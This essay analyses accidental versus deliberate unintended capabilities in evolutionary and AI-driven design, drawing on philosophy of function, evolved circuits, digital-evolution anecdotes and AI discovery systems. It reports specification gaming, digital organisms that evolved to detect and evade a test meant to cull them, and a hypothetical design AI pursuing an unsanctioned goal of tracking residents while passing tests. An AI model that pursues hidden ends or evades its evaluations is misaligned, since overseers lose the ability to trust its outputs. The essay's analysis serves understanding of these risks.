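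Producing complex strings is easier than certifying that they are complex. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) point out that a program that lists every string in order will produce strings of ever greater complexity. They consider this trivial, and define a stronger kind of open-ended evolution in which complexity keeps growing without large drops and random strings count as simple. They prove that such a system must be undecidable, meaning roughly that no algorithm can answer every question about its future states. On their account, lasting novelty requires unpredictability. Chaitin (2010), in *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity*, models evolution as hill-climbing by randomly mutated programs, and shows in two such models that fitness keeps increasing.

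The dispute matters little for a single unintended capability, such as detecting people, because a heating loop needs to find it only once. The engineers can also test for it once they suspect it.

Holloway also argues that evolved programs tend to be "quick hacks" and that humans are the only known source of fundamental insights. Both are empirical claims that the theorem does not support. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are evidence against the claim about insights. Evolved programs may often be quick hacks, but a quick hack can also be an unintended capability.

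### When a language model makes the proposals

A language model that draws on existing code and engineering concentrates its tries in part of the search space, which helps if the target lies there. In Dembski and Marks's terms, doubling the chance of success per try adds one bit of information, and halving it by favouring the wrong region subtracts one. Similarly, somebody who wrongly believes that a lock's combination has only odd digits may never open it.

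Even a moderate improvement in the odds per try can change what a short run finds. Suppose a random change has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some ability, and a change proposed by a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Over 700 experiments, the number in Karpathy's two-day run, the probability of producing the ability at least once would be 0.07% with random changes and about 50% with the model's proposals.

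Informed proposals can also find improvements that a hill-climber can't reach. Imagine that a 20-digit design improves only when five particular digits change together, and that any smaller change makes it worse. A program that flips one digit at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the better design. One that flips five random digits has a one-in-15,504 chance per try. A proposer that treats the five digits as a unit could succeed immediately, much as a programmer who renames a variable changes it everywhere at once.

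The same knowledge affects which unrequested abilities appear. A model that has learned from descriptions of thermostats that sense when people are out might propose a detector once in every 100 designs instead of once in every 10,000. A million candidates would then include 10,000 detectors, of which 5,000 would pass the same test as before, along with 990 other controllers. Detectors would make up about 83% of the designs that pass instead of 5%, with no change to the specification or the evaluator. But if the model proposed those controllers because empty houses need less heat, their ability to detect people would no longer be accidental.

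## What separates accidental from deliberate novelty?

Two heating controllers could have identical code even though random changes produced one and a language model designed the other to save energy in empty houses. They would detect people equally well and differ only in their histories. "Accidental" can refer to three parts of such a history: how a change arose, why the loop kept it, and what anyone intended by it. A change can be accidental in one of these respects but not in another. For example, the loop may keep a random change for a good reason. A deliberate change may also have effects that its proposer never considered.

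### Four cases

Suppose that four design loops each produce a controller that can tell whether anyone is home, although no specification mentions this.

- Case A, an unused by-product: To allow for the weather, the controller separates slow changes in humidity from quick ones. It uses the slow changes and ignores the quick ones, which come mostly from people cooking, washing and breathing. The quick changes reveal whether anyone is home, but nothing the controller does depends on them.
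- Case B, a blind find that helped: A random change makes the controller turn the heat down when the humidity suddenly falls. The loop keeps this change because it saves energy while people are out.
- Case C, a means to the assigned goal: A design AI (an AI model that proposes designs) works out that empty houses need less heat, and adds a detector to save energy.
- Case D, a means to another end: A design AI adds a detector in order to build up a record of when the residents are out, an end that its developers never set. The detector also saves energy, so the design passes the test.

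The developers did not intend the ability in any of the four cases. It is accidental in cases A and B, where nothing was aiming at it, and deliberate in cases C and D, so an ability can be deliberate even when the developers did not intend it. Case D is only a possibility, and whether real AI systems have such ends is a separate question.

### What makes a change blind?

The idea of a blind change comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do. *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge", but also raises the worry that such a theory may be true by definition.

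Much depends on what "blind" means, and Campbell gave examples instead of a precise definition. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings:

- Random: every possible change is equally likely.
- Undirected: the factors that decide which changes survive have no influence on which changes arise.
- Unjustified: the proposer does not know in advance whether the change will work.

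When biologists call mutation blind, they mean that it is undirected, so a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. Mutations are still not all equally likely, since some parts of a genome mutate more often than others and ultraviolet light raises the rate. Mutation is directed toward a trait only if it is more likely to add the trait than remove it, and this is because the trait is useful. A program that adds humidity rules more often than it deletes them, regardless of the score, is biased but undirected.

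In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) admits that he once wrongly equated blind variation with random variation. Campbell had never required blind variation to be random, and he counted systematic search as blind too. A program that tries every thermostat setting in order is as blind as one that picks settings at random, because neither takes account of which settings are likely to work.

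Knowledge helps distinguish deliberate novelty from accidental novelty. Kronfeldner gives the example of August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both to think of the ring and to judge whether it fitted the evidence. Kronfeldner calls this overlap "coupling". Proposals are undirected when there is no coupling, while complete coupling would make every proposal succeed and testing unnecessary. A design AI that knows something about heating falls between these extremes, so its proposals can be directed but still unjustified.

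Such knowledge is plausibly itself a product of blind search, but that does not make case C the same as case B. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that people's expectations about what will work come from earlier trial and error. A language model's proposals may likewise rest on the mistakes of generations of heating engineers whose writing it learned from. But an engineer who learned from wasted fuel that empty houses need less heat, and then designs a detector, has still designed it on purpose.

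A model might also propose detectors out of habit, because many thermostats in its training text have them. The engineers could check for this by telling the model that energy is free. If it stops proposing detectors, they were probably meant to save energy. If it continues, it may be following a habit or have some other purpose. A detector that came only from habit belongs in case B if the loop kept it for its score, because nothing chose it for what it would do.

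Gradient training is harder to classify. The error used to judge the result also determines each change, so the changes are directed in Kronfeldner's terms, but they involve no plan for a detector. In the four-way division used here, an ability that arises this way belongs in case B if it reduces the error and in case A if it is an unused by-product.

The order in which designs appear does not reliably show whether the search was blind. Psychologists have debated this using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (Gabora, 2011) points out that a lack of similarity between successive sketches is not evidence of selection. A design AI could likewise move between very different controllers and choose each one for a reason.

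### Where a trait came from and what it does now

The skull bones of young mammals have not yet fused, and the gaps between them help the animals through the birth canal. Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, although they only have to get out of a broken egg. He inferred that the gaps arose from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) gave that name to traits that evolved for another use, or for none, and later took on their present role. An adaptation, by contrast, is a trait that natural selection built for its present role. Feathers may have been both at different times. In one common account, which Gould and Vrba use without vouching for it, feathers evolved for warmth, then helped the ancestors of birds catch insects, and only later made flight possible.

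The detector in case A is a potential exaptation. Suppose the company later asks the loop to also switch off lights in empty houses. A single random change could connect the ignored humidity signal to the lights and immediately improve the score. The ability to detect people would then be an exaptation. If later cycles made the signal more accurate for controlling the lights, those refinements would be adaptations.

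Gould and Vrba regard unused traits as a large pool of material for later evolution, and write that "all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their effects". An unused ability in a controller can also matter later, because it may need only one more change to become useful, while a design loop starting from nothing would need many.

Some biologists think the term "exaptation" does more harm than good. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) argues that a change of use does not need new terminology, giving the example of penguin wings, which selection modified from flying to swimming. This objection is reasonable for traits that already had a use, and Gould and Vrba say they would not have written their paper if all exaptations had begun as adaptations. They were more concerned with traits that began with no use, and the humidity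 signal in case A is one of these.

Their warning against inferring a trait's origin from its present use also applies to design loops. If the engineers disabled detection and the score got worse, they would know that detection was helping, but not whether it came from a random change, a design AI or an old by-product. Biologists often have to reconstruct such histories from fossils, but engineers can save every version of a design along with the reasons a design AI gave for it. Those reasons are useful evidence, though they may be wrong.

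### Functions and lucky effects

Philosophers have a related debate about what separates a part's function from its other effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. As Godfrey-Smith explains, Larry Wright argued that a useful effect is a function only if the part is there because of that effect. Otherwise it is a lucky benefit. By this standard, detecting people is not a function of the controller in case A. In case B, the ability also arose by accident, but it became a function because the loop kept the design for the energy that detection saved.

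*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) develops this historical view. Roughly, a thing can acquire a proper function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exist because they did it. Or it may come from a device that has that job and normally does it by making things of this kind. In case B, the first controller with the random change does not have the proper function of detecting people, but its copies do. In case C, the detector has the function of saving energy from the start, because that is the design AI's job. It would have this function even if it did not work, just as a broken can opener is still for opening cans.

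Millikan accepts that, on this view, a person's exact double would have a heart with no proper function if the double had formed by chance from molecules coming together, because the heart would have the wrong history. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan replies that intuitions about imaginary cases do not refute her claim, because it is a scientific one about what functions are, like the chemists' claim that water is H₂O.

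Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that scientists usually describe a part's function to explain what the whole system can do, not why the part is there. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function is to tell the time, but that does not explain how it got there.

The two accounts are useful for different questions. The risk to residents from a burglar who reads the controller's records depends on what the system can do, regardless of how the detector arose. Engineers who want to know whether their next controller will have a detector need to know how this one arose.

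### Means and coincidences

Aristotle's example of chance is a man who goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) retells it with the man going to buy vegetables and the debtor paying him. Both had reasons to be there, but neither came to meet the other. Aristotle reserved "chance" for coincidences that involve purposeful action, and used "spontaneity" more widely for events that look purposeful although nobody aimed at them. Such events still have causes. In case A, the engineers measure humidity to keep people comfortable, and people breathe out moisture for reasons of their own, so the humidity reading also gives the controller a sign that someone is home.

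Fourie contrasts such coincidences with what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. Nobody has to build a house, but anyone who does needs materials such as bricks and beams. Fourie argues that a goal given to an AI system can similarly require means that nobody specified. For example, a system that has to plan far ahead with limited resources may need to acquire more.

Case C resembles this, but "necessity" is too strong, because a controller could save much of the same energy by learning when the household is usually out. Cummins makes a similar point that a part's function cannot explain why that part is there instead of another that does the same job. The goal of saving energy makes detection likely only to the extent that detection works better than the alternatives. The same pressure operates in case B, because the evaluator gives a detector the same score whether or not anyone meant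 to build it.

### Is a lucky guess accidental?

Simonton describes a lucky guess with three numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that the proposer thinks of the idea straight away is p, its usefulness is u, and the proposer's advance knowledge of that usefulness is v. He measures how "sighted" an idea is by

s = p · u · v

and how creative it is by

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

A lucky guess has p and u close to 1 and v close to 0. Simonton's example is a chemist who tries a common catalyst on a new reaction with no sound reason to expect it to work, and finds that it does. Such a guess has almost no sightedness, so he counts it as blind. An idea can also be partly blind and partly guided. For example, if p and v are both 0.5 and u is 1, then s and c are both 0.25.

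These numbers measure what the proposer knew, not what it was trying to do. Suppose a design AI proposes detecting people by their effect on humidity, without knowing whether the sensor is good enough, and the detector works. The AI was lucky, but it was trying to detect people to save energy, so this is case C.

Now suppose the model proposes turning the heat down when the humidity falls, on the mistaken assumption that people feel warmer in dry air. Energy use drops and nobody complains, because the humidity usually falls when people have gone out. The model was again working toward the assigned goal, and it succeeded. But it did not propose the rule as a way to detect people, so that ability is accidental and belongs in case B.

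The model made the second guess in order to save energy, and the engineers set up the whole loop for the same purpose. If that purpose were enough to make detection deliberate, then every ability that helped the score would also be deliberate, including those that came from random changes.

The model did not know whether either guess would work, but that does not make both guesses accidental. If it did, much ordinary research would be accidental too. Simonton writes that when James Watson was working out how the bases pair inside DNA, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, which gave each about a one-in-four chance. Watson did not know which one would fit, but he did not find it by accident, because he was looking for it.

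A lucky guess by a model seeking the goal is therefore accidental only if the model was not aiming for the function that resulted. Some cases are borderline, such as a model that proposes responding to "signs of activity" without specifying whose. The classification can also change over time. If the model examined the humidity rule, realised that it detected people and improved it for that reason, the improvements would belong in case C even though the original ability belonged in case B.

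This distinction doesn't require the model to be conscious of its aims. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, ask whether creativity needs a special process such as intentional reasoning, and leave the question open. Accidental and deliberate novelty can still be told apart by whether a proposal depended on what the function was expected to do.

### Why the distinction matters

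An ability that first arose by accident can still be likely to appear again. In case B, another long run with the same score may well find a detector, because the evaluator will favour it. In case C, even a short run may find one, since the design AI already has a reason to propose it. In case A, the by-product will probably return if most good controllers need to separate quick changes in humidity from slow ones. Otherwise, it may disappear. In case D, the ability may appear in any product that the same AI helps to design, including products unrelated to heating.

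The cases also differ in whether tighter tests would remove the ability. Suppose the engineers penalise any controller that behaves differently when people are out. The by-product in case A would pass this test because it does not affect the controller's behaviour. To find it, the engineers would have to examine the controller's internal signals. In case B, the penalty would remove the advantage that had kept the detector in the population, though the loop might then find a version that the test missed. In case C, if the design AI took the penalty into account, it would probably look for another way to save energy, such as learning the household's routine. In case D, the AI would still have a reason to record when people are out and might look for a way that the test did not cover. The engineers would have to change the AI or limit what it could put into a design.

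Fourie argues that AI developers cannot remove such behaviour as they would fix a software bug, because some of it follows from the assigned goal and nobody can foresee every coincidence. He recommends managing it by changing the system's goals, limits and surroundings. This is sound advice, but developers need not accept every ability they find. The heating engineers, for example, may be able to delete the humidity signal once they know about it.

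Responsibility depends on what people could have known and prevented, so calling an ability accidental does not settle who is to blame. The engineers chose the score and the sensors and decided to install the controller. In case B, they could have foreseen that a score based on energy would favour designs that respond to empty houses, even if they could not predict which design would win. In case D, a company that had trained the design AI and sold it to them might share the blame, particularly if it knew about the AI's other goal. If the design AI in case C stated in its written reasons that its detector sensed when residents were out, the engineers could hardly say they had no way of knowing.

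## What has evolutionary design produced that nobody asked for?

Since the 1990s, researchers have used evolutionary algorithms to design circuits, antennas and robots, and some of the results had abilities that no specification mentioned. The algorithms proposed changes blindly, by random mutation and often by crossover, which combines parts of two parent designs. Any unintended ability they produced was therefore either an unused by-product (case A) or a blind discovery that raised the design's score (case B).

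### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson set out to evolve a circuit that could tell two tones apart. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be reset by software. The chip had 4,096 cells, and the evolutionary algorithm could use 100 of them in one corner. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set what each cell did and which neighbours it took inputs from. The input was a square wave of 1 or 10 kilohertz, and the output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

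Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock or a few external components to time the input, but the circuit had neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The loop started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. If S₁ and S₁₀ are the total readings for the low and high tones, the score was proportional to

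|k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. In earlier attempts, the evaluator had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Those attempts failed, and he concluded that the score must reward very small improvements. The best design passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations each.

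None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks and covered about 5,000 generations, or some 250,000 tests.

Thompson then held the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which cells mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers avoid such effects because they want each gate to be either on or off. The evolutionary process did not enforce that convention because it scored circuits only on their output voltage.

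The circuit was meant to distinguish the tones, but nobody asked for it to use stray physical effects. This is an example of case B, because the loop kept the effects for raising the score. They have no obvious use outside the circuit, so they are a weaker example of an unintended capability than the heating controller's ability to detect people.

The circuit also had something like a case A ability. Its timing depended on physical properties that change with temperature. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, and both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. Someone who fed in a tone from that range could in principle have used the circuit as a crude thermometer, though the score never rewarded this.

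Later accounts make the circuit sound more delicate than Thompson's own tests suggest. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of its particular chip. According to Thompson, it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved and made errors a small fraction of the time outside that range. He suspected that it might fail on another chip of the same type, but the 1997 test only moved the designs to a different part of the same chip. The best design lost about 7% of its score there, but another in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

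### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular alternating signal. Layzell's algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kilohertz, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The score was

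a + k · (f_min/f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a scaling factor. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, taken over two milliseconds, are f_min and f_max, so their ratio rewards a steady signal. A circuit at 60 hertz or below scored only a.

Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation would not have guided the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. He had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from outside, and the one he expected was the 50-hertz hum of the mains, so he set the 60-hertz limit to keep it from counting as oscillation.

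Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

Receiving radio waves is a clear example of case B. It is a distinct function with uses unrelated to oscillators. It is also specification gaming, because the circuits earned points for a signal they had not generated. Unlike many loopholes, this one required a new ability, since the circuits had to work as radio receivers to exploit it.

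Bird and Layzell also report that many of the circuits that failed to oscillate responded to people. When somebody brought a hand close, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed. The circuits' sensitive inputs, which helped them pick up radio waves, also explain this effect. The score did not reward this response, so it belongs in case A, like the humidity signal that reveals whether a house is occupied.

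Other circuits relied on equipment in the room. One kind of oscillator worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because it gave them an electrical path to ground. Replacing the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones could change its frequency by 30%.

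### An antenna that did what its designers asked

An evolved design can look strange without having any unrequested ability. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission that launched three small satellites on 22 March 2006. The antenna had to provide a minimum signal strength over a range of directions, work at set frequencies, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. The algorithm built designs from instructions to add a wire or turn by some angle. It scored each design by multiplying three penalties, which were for a poor electrical match, for missing the target signal strength, and for the number of directions in which the signal was too weak.

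While the first antenna was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the satellites also needed coverage directly overhead. The symmetry of the first design's four identical arms left a blind spot there. The engineers switched to a single arm, revised the score and had a new prototype within a month. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair a contractor designed by conventional methods.

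This success belongs in none of the four cases, because only the antenna's form was unexpected. "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have," Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center said in a release carried by SpaceNews. Other forms would also have worked. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* notes that the engineers used two algorithms that scored and described antennas differently, and both produced designs that met the original requirements.

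### Unrequested abilities in simulations

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because the programmer has to decide in advance which signals exist and how they affect the design. They knew of only one earlier device comparable to their radio. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a dish of ferrous sulphate and rewarded useful growth with more current. In about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

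A design can use patterns in a simulation that the programmer has not noticed, although a simulated circuit cannot receive radio waves if the simulator leaves them out. Lehman and colleagues give several examples. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and selected 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the researchers involved as co-authors. The paper appeared in a journal in 2020, and the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues is its sequel.

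Some of the anecdotes involve a more interesting ability, but many describe simple specification gaming. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over.

One team evolved small computer programs, called digital organisms, to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether it was on the trail and which way to turn, but not where the trail ended. It gained points for going further along the trail and lost them for stepping off, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step past the end. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. The ability to count steps belongs in case B. A fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of a different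 length.

Another team searched for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers open around it, after which the arm could carry it. This is case B again, but here the researchers had deliberately blocked the usual way of grasping while keeping a goal that grasping helped to achieve.

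In a third experiment, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

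Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only part of the time, so one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

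The ability to recognise the test also belongs in case B. Lehman and colleagues call it "playing dead", but the organisms had no plan to deceive anyone. The system deleted the fast copiers it could identify and left the rest, so the test selected for the ability to evade it. Ofria had specified every input in the simulation but didn't realise that organisms could use them to tell whether they were being tested.

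### What the anecdotes leave out

These cases show that blind search can produce abilities nobody requested, but not how often it does so. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody has counted the experiments that produced no surprises. If the 90 submissions came from 10,000 experiments, about one experiment in 110 led to a submission. If they came from a million, about one in 11,000 did.

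The ordinary scientific literature has the opposite bias because, according to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat such results as obstacles, fix the bug and publish only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues rely on researchers' reports of their own expectations, but surprise depends on the observer, and they note that experienced people develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. They suggest that a survey could measure how often researchers are surprised, but it would miss unrequested abilities that nobody noticed. Case A abilities are especially easy to miss because they don't affect the score. For example, the circuits that responded to a hand would have seemed ordinary if nobody had reached toward them.

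Some experiments do provide counts, but mostly for functions the researchers wanted. Half of Layzell's runs produced an oscillator. In about half of the populations in an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, digital organisms evolved the ability to check whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, using anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions. In some populations, the path to this ability included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness in half, so a program that accepted only improvements could not have followed those paths.

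The unrequested abilities were also small, and several depended on one chip, one room or one trail. Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms that have become specialised for unchanging surroundings. Some evolved solutions are robust, though. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, and some got there by spinning instead of steering smoothly. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning worked better than the textbook method at high speeds and was less affected by differences between robots.

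Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. This should make the circuits depend much less on one laboratory's conditions. Some unintended abilities would remain, but they would be more likely to work elsewhere.

### Could artificial evolution produce intelligence?

Natural selection is also a blind search. It favours organisms that leave more offspring, yet it produced human intelligence, which is far more capable than any of these circuits and which nobody had specified as a goal. Intelligence presumably belongs in case B, since it helped our ancestors survive, though some of its uses, such as proving theorems, may have begun as by-products.

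Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ask whether this means that artificial evolution could do the same. They set out what they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not very hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to match the relevant work of natural selection on a human timescale.
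4. Therefore, evolutionary algorithms will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence.

To assess the third premise, they estimate the cost of simulating the nervous systems in which evolution took place. The world contains about 10^19 insects. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiply by ten to allow for other animals. A computer that replayed a billion years in one year would have to run a billion times faster than life. With a simple model neuron that needs 1,000 operations per second, the total is

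10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model is. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. Computers were then becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, so at that rate they would take about a century to reach even the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste. For example, a great deal of evolution went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and reliably lethal mutations kept appearing. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and find no good basis for choosing between these figures. Their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which natural selection did not require. They think an artificial environment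 designed to reward reasoning would probably be more efficient than a copy of nature. The evolved radio gives some reason for caution, because it depended on physical details that a simulator would probably have left out, but intelligence may not depend on such details.

The second premise faces a different objection. Everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve comes from a planet where it did. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would look back and find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is filtered by the need for an observer. The anecdotes about digital evolution have a milder version of the problem, since researchers could have counted the runs that produced nothing unusual.

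How much this matters depends on an unsettled question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. Everyone in the heads world is in one of those ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world are, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings the odds back to even.

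The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved does not help determine whether intelligence evolves easily, so other evidence is needed.

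Octopuses evolved complex nervous systems, memory and tool use independently of humans. Our last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Humans could not be here to study intelligence unless it had evolved in our own lineage, but we could have existed without clever animals elsewhere. Octopuses therefore suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to evolve a nervous system, which the common ancestor already had, or to get from clever animals to human-level intelligence.

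The timing of human evolution provides another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing them all within time t is then roughly proportional to t^n, so planets that succeed will tend to do so late. Humans appeared about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of perhaps 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would finish at least that early is

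(4.4/5.5)^7 ≈ 0.21

and it falls with each additional step. The model therefore counts against a long series of hard steps, and it makes more than one since the human and chimpanzee lines separated very unlikely. It does not limit how hard any single step was. The physicist Brandon Carter also argued that the late arrival of humans counts against very easy evolution, since intelligence would then usually appear much sooner.

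Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the observation-selection objection weakens the second premise without defeating it. They are more doubtful about the third, because computing might never become cheap enough. They also consider a broader argument that drops this premise and holds that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers can probably find some way to do it too, without having to repeat natural selection's work. A design loop whose proposals draw on existing knowledge may need far fewer trials, so building intelligence does not necessarily require as much computing as replaying evolution would.

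## What have AI-run discovery systems found that people did not expect?

The evolved circuits came from random mutation. Newer discovery systems learn by trial and error or use language models to write proposals, and they have found moves, experiments and proofs that surprised their developers. In most of these cases, the developers had specified the goal but did not foresee the solution. These are weaker examples of unintended capability than the heating controller, which could detect people even though no one had requested that ability.

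Many of the accounts come from the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, which covers the work of more than 100 researchers. The editors asked for stories through their networks and on social media, and approached some researchers directly, including people who had already told them a story at a conference. Of the 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from public sources such as interviews and blog posts.

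The call was for AI behaviour that had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". The collection therefore has the same selection problem as the earlier one by Lehman and colleagues, and it probably overstates the share of surprises that were unwelcome.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its famous 37th move, a shoulder hit, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. David Silver explains that Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Marc Lanctot, who helped build the program, watched the game from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves to the room. Baker knew both Go and the program well, but the move surprised him. He stopped, then tried to work out what it was for. Lanctot recalls that they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would turn out.

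The move was more than a fluke. Lanctot cites work by Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players have improved since superhuman programs introduced moves like it.

In 2017, a poker program called Libratus beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, even though its developers gave them a record of all its hands at the end of each day. Noam Brown, who led the work, says that people usually bet up to about one or perhaps one and a half times the pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot. Good players had dismissed such bets because bad players make them for no reason, but many professionals now use them.

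In both games, the developers set out to build a program that wins, and they succeeded. The programs' methods were new to the experts, which counts against Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put in. But a move such as the shoulder hit on the fifth line is useful only for playing Go, which is what the developers intended the program to do.

### A quantum experiment that broke its designer's limit

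In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light with linked properties. If two entangled photons always have the same colour, which may be red, green or blue, their entanglement has three dimensions, one for each colour. Krenn wanted to produce more complex kinds of entanglement.

His program simulated what each piece of equipment in his laboratory does to light. It combined lasers, beam splitters and other parts at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported any state in which all the photons were maximally entangled. When an arrangement produced an interesting result, the program added it to the list of available parts, so that later designs could use the whole arrangement as a single part.

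Krenn allowed the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Each of the three states of one pair could combine with each of the three states of the other, so he thought 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions was the maximum possible. A week later, the program had found a design that reached ten.

Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand why the design worked. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produces all the photons or the second one does, and the paths make the photons appear to have passed through both. The two possibilities remain in superposition, so the photons' source becomes another property that can be used for entanglement.

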